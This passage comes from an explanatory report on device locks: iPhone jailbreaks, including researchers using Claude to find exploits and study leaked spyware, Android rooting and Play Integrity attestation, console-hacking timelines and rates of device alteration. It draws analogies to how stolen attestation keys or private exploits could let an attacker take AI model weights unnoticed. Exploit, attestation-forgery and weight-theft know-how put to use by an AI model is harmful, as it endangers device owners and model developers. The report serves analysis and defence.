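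Ordinary owners got nothing they could use. Esser told the German news site Heise that the team did not plan to release a finished tool, though it might later publish a demonstration of the technique, according to *iPhone Duo взломали в день старта продаж* (2026). Nobody else seems to have released one by December 2026 either. The public position then depended mostly on the chip:

| Chips | iPhones | Position in December 2026 |
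|---|---|---|
| A5 to A11 | 4S to X | checkm8 opens the boot ROM for good |
| A12 and A13 | XS, XR and 11 | usbliter8 opens the boot ROM for good; Dopamine covers iOS 26.0 and 26.0.1 on the 11 |
| A14 to A17 | 12 to 15 | Dopamine covers some versions up to 17.3.1; no public tool for iOS 27 |
| A18 | 16 | No public tool |
| A19 and newer | 17, 18 Pro and Duo | Calif has demonstrated jailbreaks on the 18 Pro and Duo; no public tool |

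### Help from AI models

Calif had first beaten Apple's memory tags on a Mac with the M5 chip. One of its researchers found the flaws on 25 April 2026, and by 1 May the team had an exploit that gave an ordinary user account full administrator rights. Calif says Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, helped find the flaws and assisted throughout. The model found them quickly because they belonged to well-known types. It was less able to get past the memory tags without help, and Calif credits its own experts with that part.

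Apple had spent five years building the protection, and a small team bypassed it in under a week. That comparison overstates the attackers' achievement, because they needed only one way through, and a Mac is an easier place to start than an iPhone because it lets its owner run any program. Calif also sells security services, including AI security, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Nobody knows how long the same experts would have needed without the model. But the exploit was real, and the team delivered its report to Apple in person.

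Esser said AI also helped with the iPhone 18 Pro jailbreak but did not explain how. A Calif researcher who had never taken apart an iPhone jailbreak used Claude to study Coruna, a commercial spyware kit for iOS 17 that had leaked in full. Calif's *Learning to Jailbreak an iPhone with Claude (Part 1)* reports that Claude adapted part of the kit to a Mac and wrote a variant of its own. Google had already caught attackers using Coruna, and Apple had repaired the flaws, so the project shows how fast AI can spread an existing skill more than it reveals new flaws.

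Apple benefits from the same tools. The security notes for iOS 27.2 list 163 repaired flaws and credit Anthropic for three and OpenAI for four, together about four per cent. Other finders may also have used AI without saying so.

Faster analysis makes late repairs riskier. On 28 September Apple fixed a flaw in its graphics software that attackers may already have used against selected people, but the iPhone XS and XR, which can't run anything newer than iOS 18, didn't get the fix until four weeks later. Calif published an article about the flaw during those four weeks. In April, Calif had shown that an autonomous system could analyse an Apple kernel flaw from information available after its repair. An AI model frozen on old hardware would be exposed to the same risk whenever its maker repaired newer machines first.

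### Public jailbreaks and private flaws

Corellium's *Why iOS Jailbreaking Is Over* argues that testers can no longer get full access to new iPhones without virtual copies, which Corellium sells. Cellebrite, a forensic firm, later wrote that new iPhones cannot be jailbroken reliably and that no public jailbreak existed for anything above iOS 18. The release of Dopamine 3.0 has since made the claim about public jailbreaks out of date. Demand also seems to have fallen. In the most popular comment on MacRumors' report about Dopamine, a reader asked whether people still jailbreak.

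The claim holds up fairly well for public tools on new phones, but it is weak evidence about whether anybody can break an iPhone. Elcomsoft's tool worked on iOS 26.0.1 100 days before Dopamine did, and on many more chips. It does not give the owner a jailbroken phone to use, but it escapes the sandbox and copies the phone's files and stored passwords, so it had already broken the protections that matter to an investigator.

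Spyware makers also keep the flaws they use private. Google's threat researchers report in *The Proliferation of DarkSword* that several surveillance companies and suspected government hackers had used the same set of iPhone exploits since at least November 2025 against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. According to iVerify, a mobile security company, exploits became so complex that the work moved from public jailbreakers to commercial firms that keep their techniques secret.

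These firms have a financial reason to keep their exploits secret. 8kSec's *Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) on iOS Deep Dive* estimates that a complete set of iPhone exploits costs between $1 million and $5 million to develop. The estimate comes from a firm that teaches iPhone security, but Apple also describes attacks that cost millions. Publishing such a set brings a hacker some fame but leads Apple to repair the flaws, while a company that keeps it private can sell it until somebody notices.

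Privately held flaws do not open every phone. Fisher's *FBI Admits Defeat* (February 2026) reported that Apple's protections had kept the FBI out of a journalist's iPhone. Apple said the same year that it knew of no successful spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode, according to Cybernews' *Apple’s Lockdown Mode faces fresh scrutiny after iPhone jailbreak video*. Elcomsoft's trouble with the iPhone 17 also suggests that the newest hardware shuts out some commercial attackers. The number of firms that can still get in is unknown, because those that can have strong reasons to keep it secret.

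Even the low estimate of $1 million is more than 1,600 times the $600 that Microsoft wanted an attack on the Xbox One to cost. That price may be enough to protect one person's photographs from most thieves, but it may not protect the weights of a valuable AI model, which an attacker needs to extract only once. The attacker would have as much reason as a spyware maker to keep the flaw secret, so the model's developer could watch the public jailbreaking sites for years without learning that the weights had been stolen.

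## Case reports: Android phones, unlocking, rooting and remote checks

Changing an iPhone's system software has always required exploiting a security flaw, but on many Android phones it has taken only a cable and a few minutes, because the maker included a setting that turns off the lock against such changes. The harder part is that a bank or game company may then refuse to deal with the altered phone.

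### What the switch does

Each maker decides whether its phones can be unlocked. For those that can, the Android Open Source Project's *Lock and unlock the bootloader* sets out the procedure. The phone leaves the factory locked, and its bootloader won't write new system software. To unlock it, the owner turns on "OEM unlocking" in the settings, connects the phone to a computer and sends a command. A thief can't reach that setting without getting past the lock screen.

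The phone then asks for confirmation, with "Do not unlock" already selected. If the owner does nothing for 30 seconds, the command fails. If the owner agrees, the phone erases all personal data, clears its working memory, and only then records that it is unlocked. If the phone recorded the change first, someone could cut the power before the erase and have an unlocked phone with the previous owner's data still on it.

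The phone then stays in the orange state, showing a warning at every start, until the owner locks it again, which erases the data a second time. The first bootloader has a separate lock that opens only when somebody presses a button on the phone, so malicious software cannot open it.

### Two ways to root a phone

Unlocking a phone does not by itself give the owner administrator rights, because the phone still runs the maker's Android, which gives those rights to no app. According to the phone repair blog Hovatek, the usual next step is to copy the start-up image, which contains the kernel and the few files it needs first, patch the copy with a tool such as Magisk, and write it back to the phone. The phone must be unlocked for this to work, because a locked phone would not start from the patched image.

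The patch adds the tool's own program to those first files. The program runs before most of Android and can later grant administrator rights to whichever apps the owner chooses. This method does not require editing the much larger system partition, so the partition's hash tree can still match.

The other way is to exploit a flaw in the kernel of a locked phone, as iPhone jailbreakers do. The results differ in almost every respect:

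| | Patching the start-up image | Exploiting a kernel flaw |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner needs | A maker that allows unlocking | A flaw that the phone's software still has |
| Personal data | Erased during unlocking | Kept |
| After a restart | Still rooted | Clean software, unless a second flaw restores the change |
| Boot state | Orange | Green |
| How the maker can stop it | Remove the switch | Repair the flaw |

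Verified boot limits the second method, which protects most owners. Copperhead explains that a factory reset should remove malware even if it had gained administrator rights, because the signed system underneath is unchanged. To survive the reset, the malware would have to attack the verification, which is much harder.

Rooting weakens that protection. According to Copperhead, if Android let apps hold administrator rights permanently, the list of approved apps would be stored with the owner's data, which nobody signs. A malicious program could then add itself to the list and regain full control at every start without altering a signed file. Makers therefore have a security reason to oppose rooting as well as a commercial one.

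### Following one request

A bank that wants to refuse rooted phones cannot rely on its app to search for a rooting tool's files, because the app learns about the phone only through the operating system. On a rooted phone, the owner controls the operating system and can make it hide the files and report any boot state. A check works only if the evidence comes from a part of the phone that Android does not control and a computer elsewhere evaluates it. Google provides such a check, the Play Integrity API, for developers to build into their apps.

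Suppose Mira opens her bank's app to send money. The bank's server sends the app a random number it has never used before. The app passes the number to Google's software on the phone and requests a verdict.

Google's software then requests a certificate from the phone's secure hardware. When the phone started, the bootloader gave this hardware a record of whether the phone was locked, which key had verified the system, and how recent its security updates were. The hardware puts these facts into the certificate and signs it with an attestation key, which other certificates link back to Google. If Mira has altered Android, her software can withhold the certificate but can't edit it without invalidating the signature.

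Google's servers check the evidence and send back a token, a sealed verdict that the phone cannot read. The app forwards the token to the bank, and the bank's server has Google decode it. xckevin, in *Android Play Integrity API*, advises developers never to let the app interpret the verdict, since the app is on the owner's phone. The bank's server should check that:

- the token names the bank's own app;
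- the app has the bank's signature;
- the random number is the one the server issued, and nobody has used it before;
- the request is recent.

As with the Lark, the random number keeps Mira from replaying an old answer.

### What the verdicts mean

According to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*, a verdict covers whether the user got the app from Google Play, whether the app is unmodified, and what kind of device it is running on. The device is described by labels. Veridium's *Device Integrity*, a manual for login software, lists four, and Google tightened the requirements for two of them in May 2025 for phones with Android 13 or later.

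| Label | What the phone has shown |
|---|---|
| Basic | It passes basic checks, but it may be unlocked or run a version of Android that Google does not recognise |
| Device | It is a genuine device that meets Android's compatibility requirements; on Android 13 and later, the proof comes from the secure hardware |
| Strong | It also has hardware proof that it started intact; on Android 13 and later, it needs a security update from the past year |
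| Virtual | It is not a phone at all, but an emulator with Google Play services that passes the checks |

Google's verdict lists every label a phone qualifies for, and Google suggests that developers allow more on phones with stronger labels. Mira's bank decides how to use the verdict, and might show her balance on a phone with only the basic label but require the device label for a transfer.

The labels are an imperfect measure of safety. The strong label requires a recent update, according to Android Enterprise Community's *Google Play Integrity API behavioral changes*, so a phone loses that label about a year after its maker stops supporting it, even if the owner has never changed anything. If the owner then installs a newer, unofficial version of Android, the phone may have fewer known flaws but get only the basic label.

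### False answers

For years, owners got around these checks by hiding the rooting tool from particular apps and making the phone look like a certified model. Google did not require hardware evidence everywhere and let each app's developer decide whether to use it, according to Android Authority, a news site about Android. Banks often required it, but many other apps did not. Since the May 2025 change, the ordinary verdict on newer phones has included hardware evidence, which Android Authority calls significantly harder to bypass.

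Faking the result is harder, but there are still several ways to do it. One is to obtain an attestation key. If somebody extracts one from a phone with weak secure hardware, or a manufacturer lets one leak, a rooting tool can use it to sign a certificate showing that a phone is locked and has recent updates. The signature is genuine even though the information is false. Unlike a maker's signing key, an attestation key has to be inside the phone, where the phone's owner can attack it.

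Google responds by publishing a list of revoked certificates, and servers that check the list reject anything signed with the corresponding keys. Revoking a key also affects honest owners, because makers have traditionally put the same key in a large batch of phones so that it cannot identify one person. Newer phones can instead get short-lived certificates from Google over the network, so a stolen key is useful for less time.

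The secure hardware could also sign a false record of the start-up, because it gets that record from the bootloader. A flaw in the first code the chip runs, which usually comes from a chip maker such as Qualcomm or MediaTek, could let an owner start an altered bootloader that reports the phone as locked and intact.

The owner of a phone rooted through a kernel flaw doesn't need to forge anything to pass the remote check. The phone started with the maker's software and the owner took control afterwards, so the hardware correctly reports a clean start. The strong label reduces this risk by requiring updates, but a phone that is eleven months behind still qualifies, and it may have many flaws that attackers have had months to study.

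### When a refusal matters

If the bank detects that Mira has rooted her phone and blocks its app, the phone stays rooted. She can still make calls, run her own programs and watch the films stored on it. She could probably use the bank's website or keep a second phone for banking. How much the block bothers her depends on how much she needs the app on that phone.

An AI developer would have the same limited power over altered copies of a model only if those copies needed the developer's server, for example to search for up-to-date information.

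The timing of revocation also matters more for a model's weights than for a bank account. Suppose a rooting tool uses a stolen attestation key to pass a server's check on Monday, and Google revokes the key on Thursday. A bank can refuse the phone from Thursday and may be able to reverse a transfer made on Monday. But if an AI developer's server released the decryption key for a model's weights on Monday, the developer can't undo the release.

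### Makers take the switch away

Remote checks leave the altered phone in its owner's hands. Several makers have recently made it harder to alter one in the first place.

SamMobile's *No more bootloader unlock for you!* (July 2025) reported that One UI 8, Samsung's version of Android at the time, removed bootloader unlocking from its phones outside the United States. American models had lost it years earlier. Android Authority checked its own Galaxy Z Fold 7, bought outside the US, and found the option missing. According to a report that OSnews quoted, the option was not just hidden from the menu, because the new bootloader no longer contained the code for unlocking. The change also affected phones people already owned once they installed the update, so owners had to choose, as with the consoles, between the newest software and control of the device.

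In 2023 Xiaomi began to block unlocking by default on phones with HyperOS, its new operating system, and required owners to apply for permission through its forum (Android Authority, 2023). Owners who unlocked would not receive HyperOS updates. By January 2025 each user could unlock one phone a year, down from three, according to Android Authority's *Yet another company makes flashing custom ROMs more restrictive* (2025), which mentions a similar limit at ASUS.

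OnePlus and Google restricted old software instead. In early 2026, OnePlus began using fuses to do this on some phones. Unlocking a phone resets Android's own rollback numbers, but it cannot restore a burnt fuse. An angry opinion piece, Android Authority's *I’ve been a OnePlus fan for 12 years* (2026), argues that owners have lost their only remedy for a bad update. It says that in the strictest designs, trying to reinstall older software can leave a $900 phone dead until somebody replaces its main board, though it presents this partly as what owners fear from OnePlus.

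Google's May 2026 update stopped the Pixel 10 from going back to older builds of Android 16. Android Authority's *Pixel 10's May update blocks Android downgrades, recovery issues remain unresolved* (2026) reported complaints from some users that a Pixel which fails partway through an installation may need recovery tools that only Google has. When Google imposed the same restriction on the Pixel 6 and Pixel 8 in 2025, it cited vulnerabilities in the older versions, according to PhoneArena's *Google may put another annoying limitation on Pixel 10 users*.

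The objection to these restrictions is mostly about ownership and aging phones. Phones often outlast their makers' support, and unofficial software can keep them in use. An owner who cannot unlock a phone has to keep using the maker's last software version, flaws included, or buy another.

### Google's check on app developers

Google has also begun to restrict apps on unaltered phones. Android users have long been able to install apps from outside Google's store (sideloading). Since 30 September 2026, participating app stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have offered the normal installation process only for apps whose developers have registered them and proved their identity to Google. Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026) reports that the rule will extend to the rest of the world from January 2027, first to seven distributors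 and then, over several months, to every source of apps.

A full developer account costs $25 and requires identification. Google's *Frequently asked questions* explains that a scammer whose app Google removes can now return at once under another name. Students and hobbyists can get a free account without showing government identification, but can share their apps with only 50 devices.

Users who want to install an unregistered app must go through what Google calls the advanced flow. They turn on developer mode, confirm that nobody is coaching them, restart the phone, wait a day and confirm again with a fingerprint, face or PIN. *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) explains that scammers often stay on the phone with a victim and invent an emergency, so the restart ends the call and the wait removes the urgency. Users who install apps from a computer with Google's developer tool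 skip this procedure.

Google says registered apps make up over 99% of installations, so most people should notice nothing. The rest include software whose developers may have good reasons not to register. According to Hauck's *F-Droid vor dem Aus*, the rule could force F-Droid, a store with about 4,600 open-source apps, to close. The Software Freedom Conservancy objects that requiring legal names puts some developers' safety at risk (*SFC signs open letter to Keep Android Open*, 2026). By November a petition against the rule had more than 318,500 signatures, according to Cybernews' *Google faces backlash over Android lockdown plans*. Keep Android Open, the campaign behind the petition, points out that Google delivers the advanced flow through Play services, so it could change or remove it without an Android update.

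*What Triggers the Gate?* (Liduma, 2026) objects to Google's rule under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which requires Google to allow apps from other sources. The Act lets a company protect the integrity of the device, which Liduma reads as covering measures that apply to everyone. Other security measures must be off by default, and users can choose to turn them on. Liduma proposes testing a measure by keeping an app's code the same and changing only who made it. If the phone then treats the app differently, the measure is not about integrity. A scanner that blocks code for trying to gain forbidden privileges passes this test. Google's rule fails because it depends on whether the developer is registered, which does not determine whether an app is malware or harmless.

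Liduma applies the same reasoning to Google's best-known statistic, that sideloaded sources had over 90 times more malware than Google Play. That figure compares sources of apps, while the rule separates registered apps from unregistered ones. The test works less well for the scams that Google emphasises, since a victim on the phone with a criminal has hardly made a free choice, and Liduma concedes that deception is the hard case. The European Commission has so far treated the question as one of how strict the conditions are, so her reading may not prevail.

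Google's rule covers only phones that Google has certified. Owners can therefore avoid it by unlocking their phones and installing an independent version of Android, unless the maker has removed the unlocking switch. The developers of GrapheneOS, an independent Android built for security, fear that owners will lose this option. In November 2026 they claimed that Google was threatening phone makers that worked with them, and said they expected it to lock the bootloaders of its own Pixel phones. Google had not yet answered a request for comment from Simons (2026, *GrapheneOS claims Google is now waging war against it*), so these remain one side's claims. Motorola plans to sell a version of its Signature 27 with GrapheneOS already installed. Buyers won't need to unlock the phone to get the system, but a bank that insists on Google's device label could still turn them away unless Google certifies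 the phone.

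## Counts: how long locks last and how many devices are altered

Hackers broke nearly every lock described so far, some within days. Yet most people who own a phone or console have never altered it.

### How long the early locks lasted

Michael Steil often presented console-hacking statistics at the Chaos Communication Congress. In 2007 he showed a table of locked devices and how long hackers had taken to break each one. He updated it in 2010, when fail0verflow included it in its talk on the PlayStation 3, and published both versions in *Playstation 3 Hacking* (Steil, 2010). The table below lists the devices in chronological order. "Homebrew" is software that hobbyists write for a device.

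| Device | Year | Protection | Time to break | What the first hackers wanted | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPad | 2010 | Signed and encrypted start-up and programs | 1 day | Homebrew | Piracy |
| iPhone | 2007 | Signed and encrypted start-up and programs | 11 days | Homebrew, use with any phone network | Piracy |
| Apple TV | 2007 | Signed bootloader | 2 weeks | Linux | Piracy of Apple's Front Row software |
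| Wii | 2006 | Encrypted start-up | 1 month | Linux | Piracy |
| PSP | 2004 | Signed start-up and programs | 2 months | Homebrew | Piracy |
| dbox2 (a television receiver) | 2000 | Signed kernel | 3 months | Linux | Free pay TV |
| Xbox | 2001 | Signed and encrypted start-up, signed programs | 4 months | Linux, homebrew | Piracy |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | Signed and encrypted programs | 6 months | Homebrew | Piracy |
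| GameCube | 2001 | Encrypted start-up | 12 months | Homebrew | Piracy |
| iPod | 2001 | Checksum | Under 12 months | Linux | None |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | Signed and encrypted start-up and programs, encrypted memory, hypervisor, fuses | 12 months | Linux, homebrew | Leaked keys |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | Signed and encrypted start-up and programs, hypervisor, fuses, sealed processor core | 4 years | Piracy, homebrew | Piracy |
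| PlayStation 2 | 1999 | Unknown | Unknown | Piracy | None |

Twelve of these devices have a figure for how long the lock lasted. If the iPod counts as 12 months, the median is 3.5 months, midway between the dbox2 at three months and the Xbox at four. The PlayStation 3 raises the mean to 8.4 months.

The Wii's entry looks too short. In a transcript of the talk *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (27th Chaos Communication Congress, 2010), a member of fail0verflow says that chips for playing copied discs were available from the beginning, but that hackers took about a year to break the Wii fully. Changing the entry to 12 months raises the median to five months.

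Steil saw a clear correlation between the quality of a lock and how long it lasted, with the GameCube as the main exception. He thought the GameCube lasted a year only because hackers were busy with the more powerful Xbox. But the iPhone and iPad also fit the correlation badly. Both had signed and encrypted start-up and were hacked within days, while the iPod had only a checksum and may have lasted almost a year. The iPad ran a version of the iPhone's operating system, which hackers had been working on for nearly three years before the iPad went on sale.

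### Consoles since 2013

Steil gave no explicit rule for when a device counts as broken. He left out the altered disc drives that from 2006 let Xbox 360 owners play copied games, because they did not let anyone run new software. He also left out George Hotz's attack on the PlayStation 3's hypervisor in January 2010, because it did not lead to a working tool.

A stricter rule is useful for the later consoles. A console counts as broken once someone has publicly shown unapproved code controlling the operating system that runs the hardware, on a retail unit and without the maker's permission. Breaking an old version of the software is enough.

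| Console | Year | Time to break, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 2017 | About 1 year |
| PlayStation 4 | 2013 | 3 years at most |
| PlayStation 5 | 2020 | 5½ years at most |
| Xbox One | 2013 | 12 years 4 months |
| Switch 2 | 2025 | Not broken after 18 months |
| Xbox Series X and Series S | 2020 | Not broken after 6 years |

Two of these times are upper limits. Hackers had jailbroken the PlayStation 4 by 2016. Linux ran on the PlayStation 5 by spring 2026, but earlier exploits had opened PlayStation 5 consoles with the first firmware.

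Adding these six consoles to Steil's twelve devices gives a median of 12 months, assuming that the PlayStation 4 and 5 each lasted at least a year. Under a looser rule that counts any unapproved code as a break, the Switch 2 would have lasted 16 months, and the median would stay the same. But the median would drop to nine months if the table also included the iPhone 18 Pro and the iPhone Duo, which Calif jailbroke within about a month and within hours, respectively. The median therefore depends more on the choice of devices than on the rule.

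### Why the times mislead

A device that nobody has broken yet has no time-to-break to record, and leaving it out makes locks look weaker than they are. An average of only the broken consoles in 2025 would have omitted the Xbox One, which had lasted longest. A median works better than a mean because it can include an unbroken device, as long as that device has already lasted longer than the median.

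A device's popularity also skews these times. Hackers prefer devices that many people own, so skilled people attacked most of the locks on a list of famous devices right away. An obscure device may last longer because nobody has tried to break its lock. Lack of interest from hackers may partly explain why the Xbox Series X lasted six years.

Public records also miss private breaks. Elcomsoft's forensic tool got into iOS 26 a hundred days before the jailbreak that MacRumors reported as the first. Some of the times also depend on whether a demonstration counts as a jailbreak. Calif demonstrated its jailbreak of iOS 27 without releasing a tool, while the wait of more than five months for an iOS 6 jailbreak, which Digital Trends reported, ended with a tool anyone could download.

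The time it takes to break a lock is a poor measure of how much of the product's life the lock covered. A year is a large part of the time a new phone is the latest model, but a small part of a console's life.

### Is Linux inevitable?

Steil drew two conclusions from his table. The first was that any popular system restricted to approved software gets hacked. He called this "Linux is inevitable", then suggested that "homebrew is inevitable" might be a better phrase.

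Nobody could disprove this claim without a deadline. A device that has lasted ten years may still be broken in the eleventh, and a device that nobody attacks may not count as popular. If the deadline is the end of sales, the Xbox One is a counterexample, because Microsoft stopped making it in 2020 and nobody took full control of it until 2026. Every other console with a time in the two tables was broken while its maker was still selling it. The Xbox Series X and Switch 2 are still on sale, so it is too early to count them.

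Steil also concluded that makers can delay a break by letting hobbyists run their own software, citing the PlayStation 3 as evidence. Sony shipped the console with OtherOS and sponsored a version of Linux for it. Linux could not use the whole machine, and speakers at the 27th Chaos Communication Congress recalled that hackers got around its limits on 3D graphics until Sony blocked the workaround with an update. Hackers otherwise left the console alone.

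In September 2009 Sony launched a slimmer PlayStation 3 without OtherOS. Hotz attacked the hypervisor the following January. In April 2010 Sony released an update, required for online play, that removed OtherOS from older consoles too. PSJailbreak appeared in August. Measured from the slim model's launch, the PlayStation 3's lock lasted 12 months, the same as the Xbox 360's. Steil concluded that the PlayStation 3 would never have been hacked if Sony had kept OtherOS.

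That is a large conclusion to draw from one console, and Steil warned in the talk that correlation is not causation. Readers of his article disputed his account of the people involved. One argued that Hotz attacked the console because nobody had done it, and had no plans to write homebrew. The same reader doubted that a company could have put PSJailbreak together in the four months between April and August. An earlier commenter had already answered the first objection by pointing out that Hotz started after the slim model came out. The objection about timing is weaker if the work began in September 2009, which would have allowed eleven months.

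PSJailbreak already let people play copied games, so pirates had what they wanted. A commenter who defended Steil's theory noticed that people were still working to bring back OtherOS, and predicted that they would end up dismantling the rest of the security, including the sealed core. The prediction has held up well. By the end of December fail0verflow had extracted the keys from that core, and its members told the audience that they did not care about piracy and wanted to run their own code.

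The consoles released since 2013 fit the theory only loosely. The Xbox One and Xbox Series X both have a developer mode. The Xbox One lasted 12 years before it was broken, and the Series X remains unbroken. Sony and Nintendo offered hobbyists nothing comparable on the PlayStation 4, PlayStation 5 or Switch, and all three were broken sooner than the Xbox One. However, Microsoft makes both Xboxes, and the strength of its lock could explain their records just as well.

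Samsung has now removed bootloader unlocking from phones that previously had it, which provides a clearer test of Steil's claim. If he is right, hobbyists who used to unlock their phones will probably start looking for flaws in them.

### Piracy as motive or side effect

Steil wrote that piracy was a side effect of hacking the devices in his table and never the reason for it. His table contradicts this for the PlayStation 2, and he accepted that piracy seemed to be a main motive for PSJailbreak.

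The commenters mostly argued about who the hackers were. One reader, who said he had developed such a hack, claimed that members of piracy groups had written several of the "Linux" hacks. He asked why some contained code to bypass checks found only in commercial games. He admitted that he had built his own hack for piracy and added obstacles to copying only to protect himself. Another reader answered that individuals with no commercial interest usually found the first flaw, and companies then turned it into a product. He agreed that the Xbox 360's disc-drive hack had been for piracy from the start.

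Much of the disagreement disappears if the person who finds a flaw and the people who use it are counted separately. Finders often wanted homebrew. The users are harder to read, because the evidence about them is poor:

- 9to5Mac's *App to pirate apps is installed by 40% of Jailbreakers?* combines a piracy site founder's estimate that 4% of iPhone users had installed its app with a separate estimate that 10% of iPhones were jailbroken. Neither number is precise enough to support the 40%.
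- Chao, Ho and colleagues (2013), in *To Root or Not to Root?*, surveyed 570 students in Hong Kong and Shanghai and found that getting paid apps free was the main reason to jailbreak. But they had told the students to interpret jailbreaking as a way to download paid apps for free.
- Groups representing publishers and software companies told the US Copyright Office in 2012 that jailbreaking increased piracy. The Office replied that they had not shown any significant relationship.

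An official mode for hobbyists may satisfy many of the people able to find a flaw in a maker's device, but it does nothing for owners who want free games.

### How many owners alter their devices

In 2010, fail0verflow counted one million users of its Homebrew Channel, a program that starts homebrew on the Wii. Nintendo had sold about 73 million Wiis, so the share was

1 / 73 = 0.0137, or about 1.4%

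The group counted users of its own software, and the figure leaves out owners who only fitted a chip to play copied discs. Still, even if all one million users had owned one of the 30 million consoles with a bootloader flaw that Nintendo could not repair, that would be only 3.3% of those consoles.

Recent figures for phones come mostly from companies that sell protection against altered phones. Talsec's *Apps Security Threats Report 2025* (2025) has the largest sample, about 366 million devices running apps that contain Talsec's free security tool. Jamf's *Security 360* (2026) covers 1.7 million phones and tablets that employers manage with Jamf's software. Zimperium's *Catch Me If You Can* (2025) also counts customers' devices. Taylor's *2025 Mobile Security Roundup* reports results from 583,039 scans by Certo, which sells a scanner for people who worry that somebody is spying on them.

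| Source | Devices | Rooted or jailbroken | How the sample may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talsec | Phones running protected apps | 0.023% in Latin America to 0.294% in North America | Owners may hide the change or avoid the apps |
| Jamf | Phones and tablets used for work | 1 in 850, or 0.12% | Employers discourage alteration |
| Zimperium | Customers' devices | 0.25% of Android, 0.04% of iOS | Rooting tools try to avoid detection |
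| Taylor | Phones whose owners ran a spyware scan | 0.28% of Android, 0.67% of iOS | Worried owners are not typical, and one phone may have several scans |

All four companies have a reason to make altered phones look like a serious problem, which makes their low figures more believable. But the figures depend heavily on the samples. Certo's figure for jailbroken iPhones is about 17 times Zimperium's. Certo also found more altered iPhones than Androids, while Zimperium found the opposite.

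A small share of phones can still be a large number. If one phone in a thousand is rooted or jailbroken, a million out of every billion are altered.

The share of iPhones that were jailbroken was once much higher. Jay Freeman, who created Cydia, the main app store for jailbroken iPhones, asked the analytics company Flurry to count them. The Next Web (2011) quotes him as saying Flurry found between 6% and 12%. Cult of Mac's *Cydia Paid $8 Million To Jailbreak Devs Last Year* (2012) dates the study to 2010. The top of Flurry's range is 300 times Zimperium's recent figure, and the bottom is nine times Certo's. The different samples explain only part of that gap.

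Cydia's numbers kept rising for a while. iClarified's *Number of Devices Running Cydia in Past Two Months* (2013) reports that Freeman counted 22.8 million devices in two months. He had an interest in showing a large audience, but he counted devices that connected to his store, which is more direct than estimating from a sample. Apple was also selling many more iPhones by then, so a record count did not necessarily mean that a larger share of them were jailbroken. By 2016 the security company Skycure found only 0.56% of iOS devices jailbroken, according to SANS (2017). Certo's rate fell from 1.55% in 2024 to 0.67% in 2025.

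For Android, the best older count comes from Google, which scanned phones for harmful apps. In October 2014, about 0.25% of devices had a rooting app that Google did not consider malicious. Zimperium gave the same share for rooted phones in 2025, but the two figures are not quite comparable because a phone can have a rooting app without being rooted. Google's figure for China was 3% to 4%. Large Chinese companies put rooting exploits into ordinary apps to add features that Android did not allow, and some did not tell users, so some of these owners may not have chosen to root their phones.

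### Why most owners leave the lock alone

Altering a phone takes time, and an update can undo the work. Freeman explained that Flurry's figure fell to 6% whenever Apple released new software, because people wanted the new features, and rose back to 12% as they jailbroke their phones again. He also told Digital Trends that each update broke almost everything in Cydia, and that his team could spend a week getting one icon back on the screen.

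Owners may also break the device. fail0verflow found the Wii's software so fragile that it spent much of its effort on a tool to repair consoles that owners had accidentally broken. Zimperium found that malware attacks were 3.5 times more frequent on rooted phones, though people who root their phones probably also install riskier apps.

Money seems to matter less. Chao and colleagues asked each student to make 16 choices between imaginary phones at different prices, and to say whether they would jailbreak the phone they chose. The "moral cost" of jailbreaking explained their answers much better than its price did. Moral cost might include guilt about piracy or, in one of the paper's examples, an Apple fan's feeling of betraying Steve Jobs. But in a sample question the jailbreak cost only HK$30 to HK$85 (about $4 to $11), so price was unlikely to matter much. The students also did not risk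 a real phone.

Zimperium points out that fewer people now need to root their phones to get what they want, because phone makers offer more ways to customise them.

Altered devices can also lose access to services. A bank app may refuse a rooted phone, and Sony keeps jailbroken PlayStation 4 consoles offline. Microsoft banned altered Xbox 360s, and developers of the altered disc-drive software kept revising it to avoid the bans. In May 2025, Nintendo changed its American user agreement to reserve the right to make a console permanently unusable if the owner bypasses its protections. Switch 2 owners soon reported that Nintendo had barred their consoles from online services after they used a cartridge that can hold copied games.

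### What the law allows

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to bypass a lock that controls access to copyrighted work, even on a device they own. The Library of Congress can grant temporary exemptions for lawful uses. Freeman filed in support of an exemption for phones that would cover bypassing a lock only to run "lawfully obtained software applications". Apple opposed the exemption, arguing that jailbreaking would damage the iPhone's "ecosystem", but the Library granted it in 2010. Apple did not object to its renewal in 2012.

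The Library has not granted a similar exemption for consoles. It allows narrower acts, such as repairing a console's disc drive, but not bypassing the lock to play games. An exemption also covers only the person who bypasses the lock and does not legalize selling the tools.

Companies and prosecutors have mostly pursued the people who publish or sell a break. Sony sued Hotz in January 2011 after he published one of the PlayStation 3's private keys, though he had not sold anything. They settled that spring, and Hotz agreed not to hack Sony's products again. Some owners had sued Sony over the removal of OtherOS, and a transcript of fail0verflow's talk became an exhibit in their case.

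Team Xecuter sold chips and software that let owners play copied games on the Switch and other consoles. The US Justice Department charged three men in 2020. One of them, Gary Bowser, pleaded guilty, and in 2022 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. He also agreed to pay Nintendo millions of dollars.

These cases probably deter sellers more than owners. Prosecutors can find a company that takes orders for chips more easily than they can find a million people who install a free program at home.

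### What an altered device costs

A simple model helps to explain how hackers can break almost every lock while few owners use the result. It has three quantities:

- *F*, the one-time cost of finding a flaw and building a tool
- *c*, the cost of altering one device, including time, money, risk and lost services
- *v*, what the altered device is worth to its owner

An owner alters a device if *v* is greater than *c*. If *N* owners do so, the average cost of each altered device is

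*F* / *N* + *c*

when the tool is free. Take Evasi0n, the free download that ended the wait for iOS 6. It jailbroke nearly seven million devices in four days, according to iClarified's *Evasi0n Jailbreaks Nearly 7 Million Devices in 4 Days* (2013). Suppose that it cost $1 million to develop. Suppose also that each owner spent half an hour, worth $10, and ran a 1% risk of ruining a $600 phone, worth another $6. Only the seven million is a measured number. The average cost is then

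$1,000,000 / 7,000,000 + $16 = $0.14 + $16 = $16.14

Almost all of it is the owner's own cost. If the flaw had been twice as hard to find, the average would have risen by only 14 cents.

Suppose a company spends the same $1 million on a chip that owners must solder into a console. Each chip costs $20 to make and sells for $50.

| Cost to the owner | Free download | Soldered chip |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | $0 | $50 |
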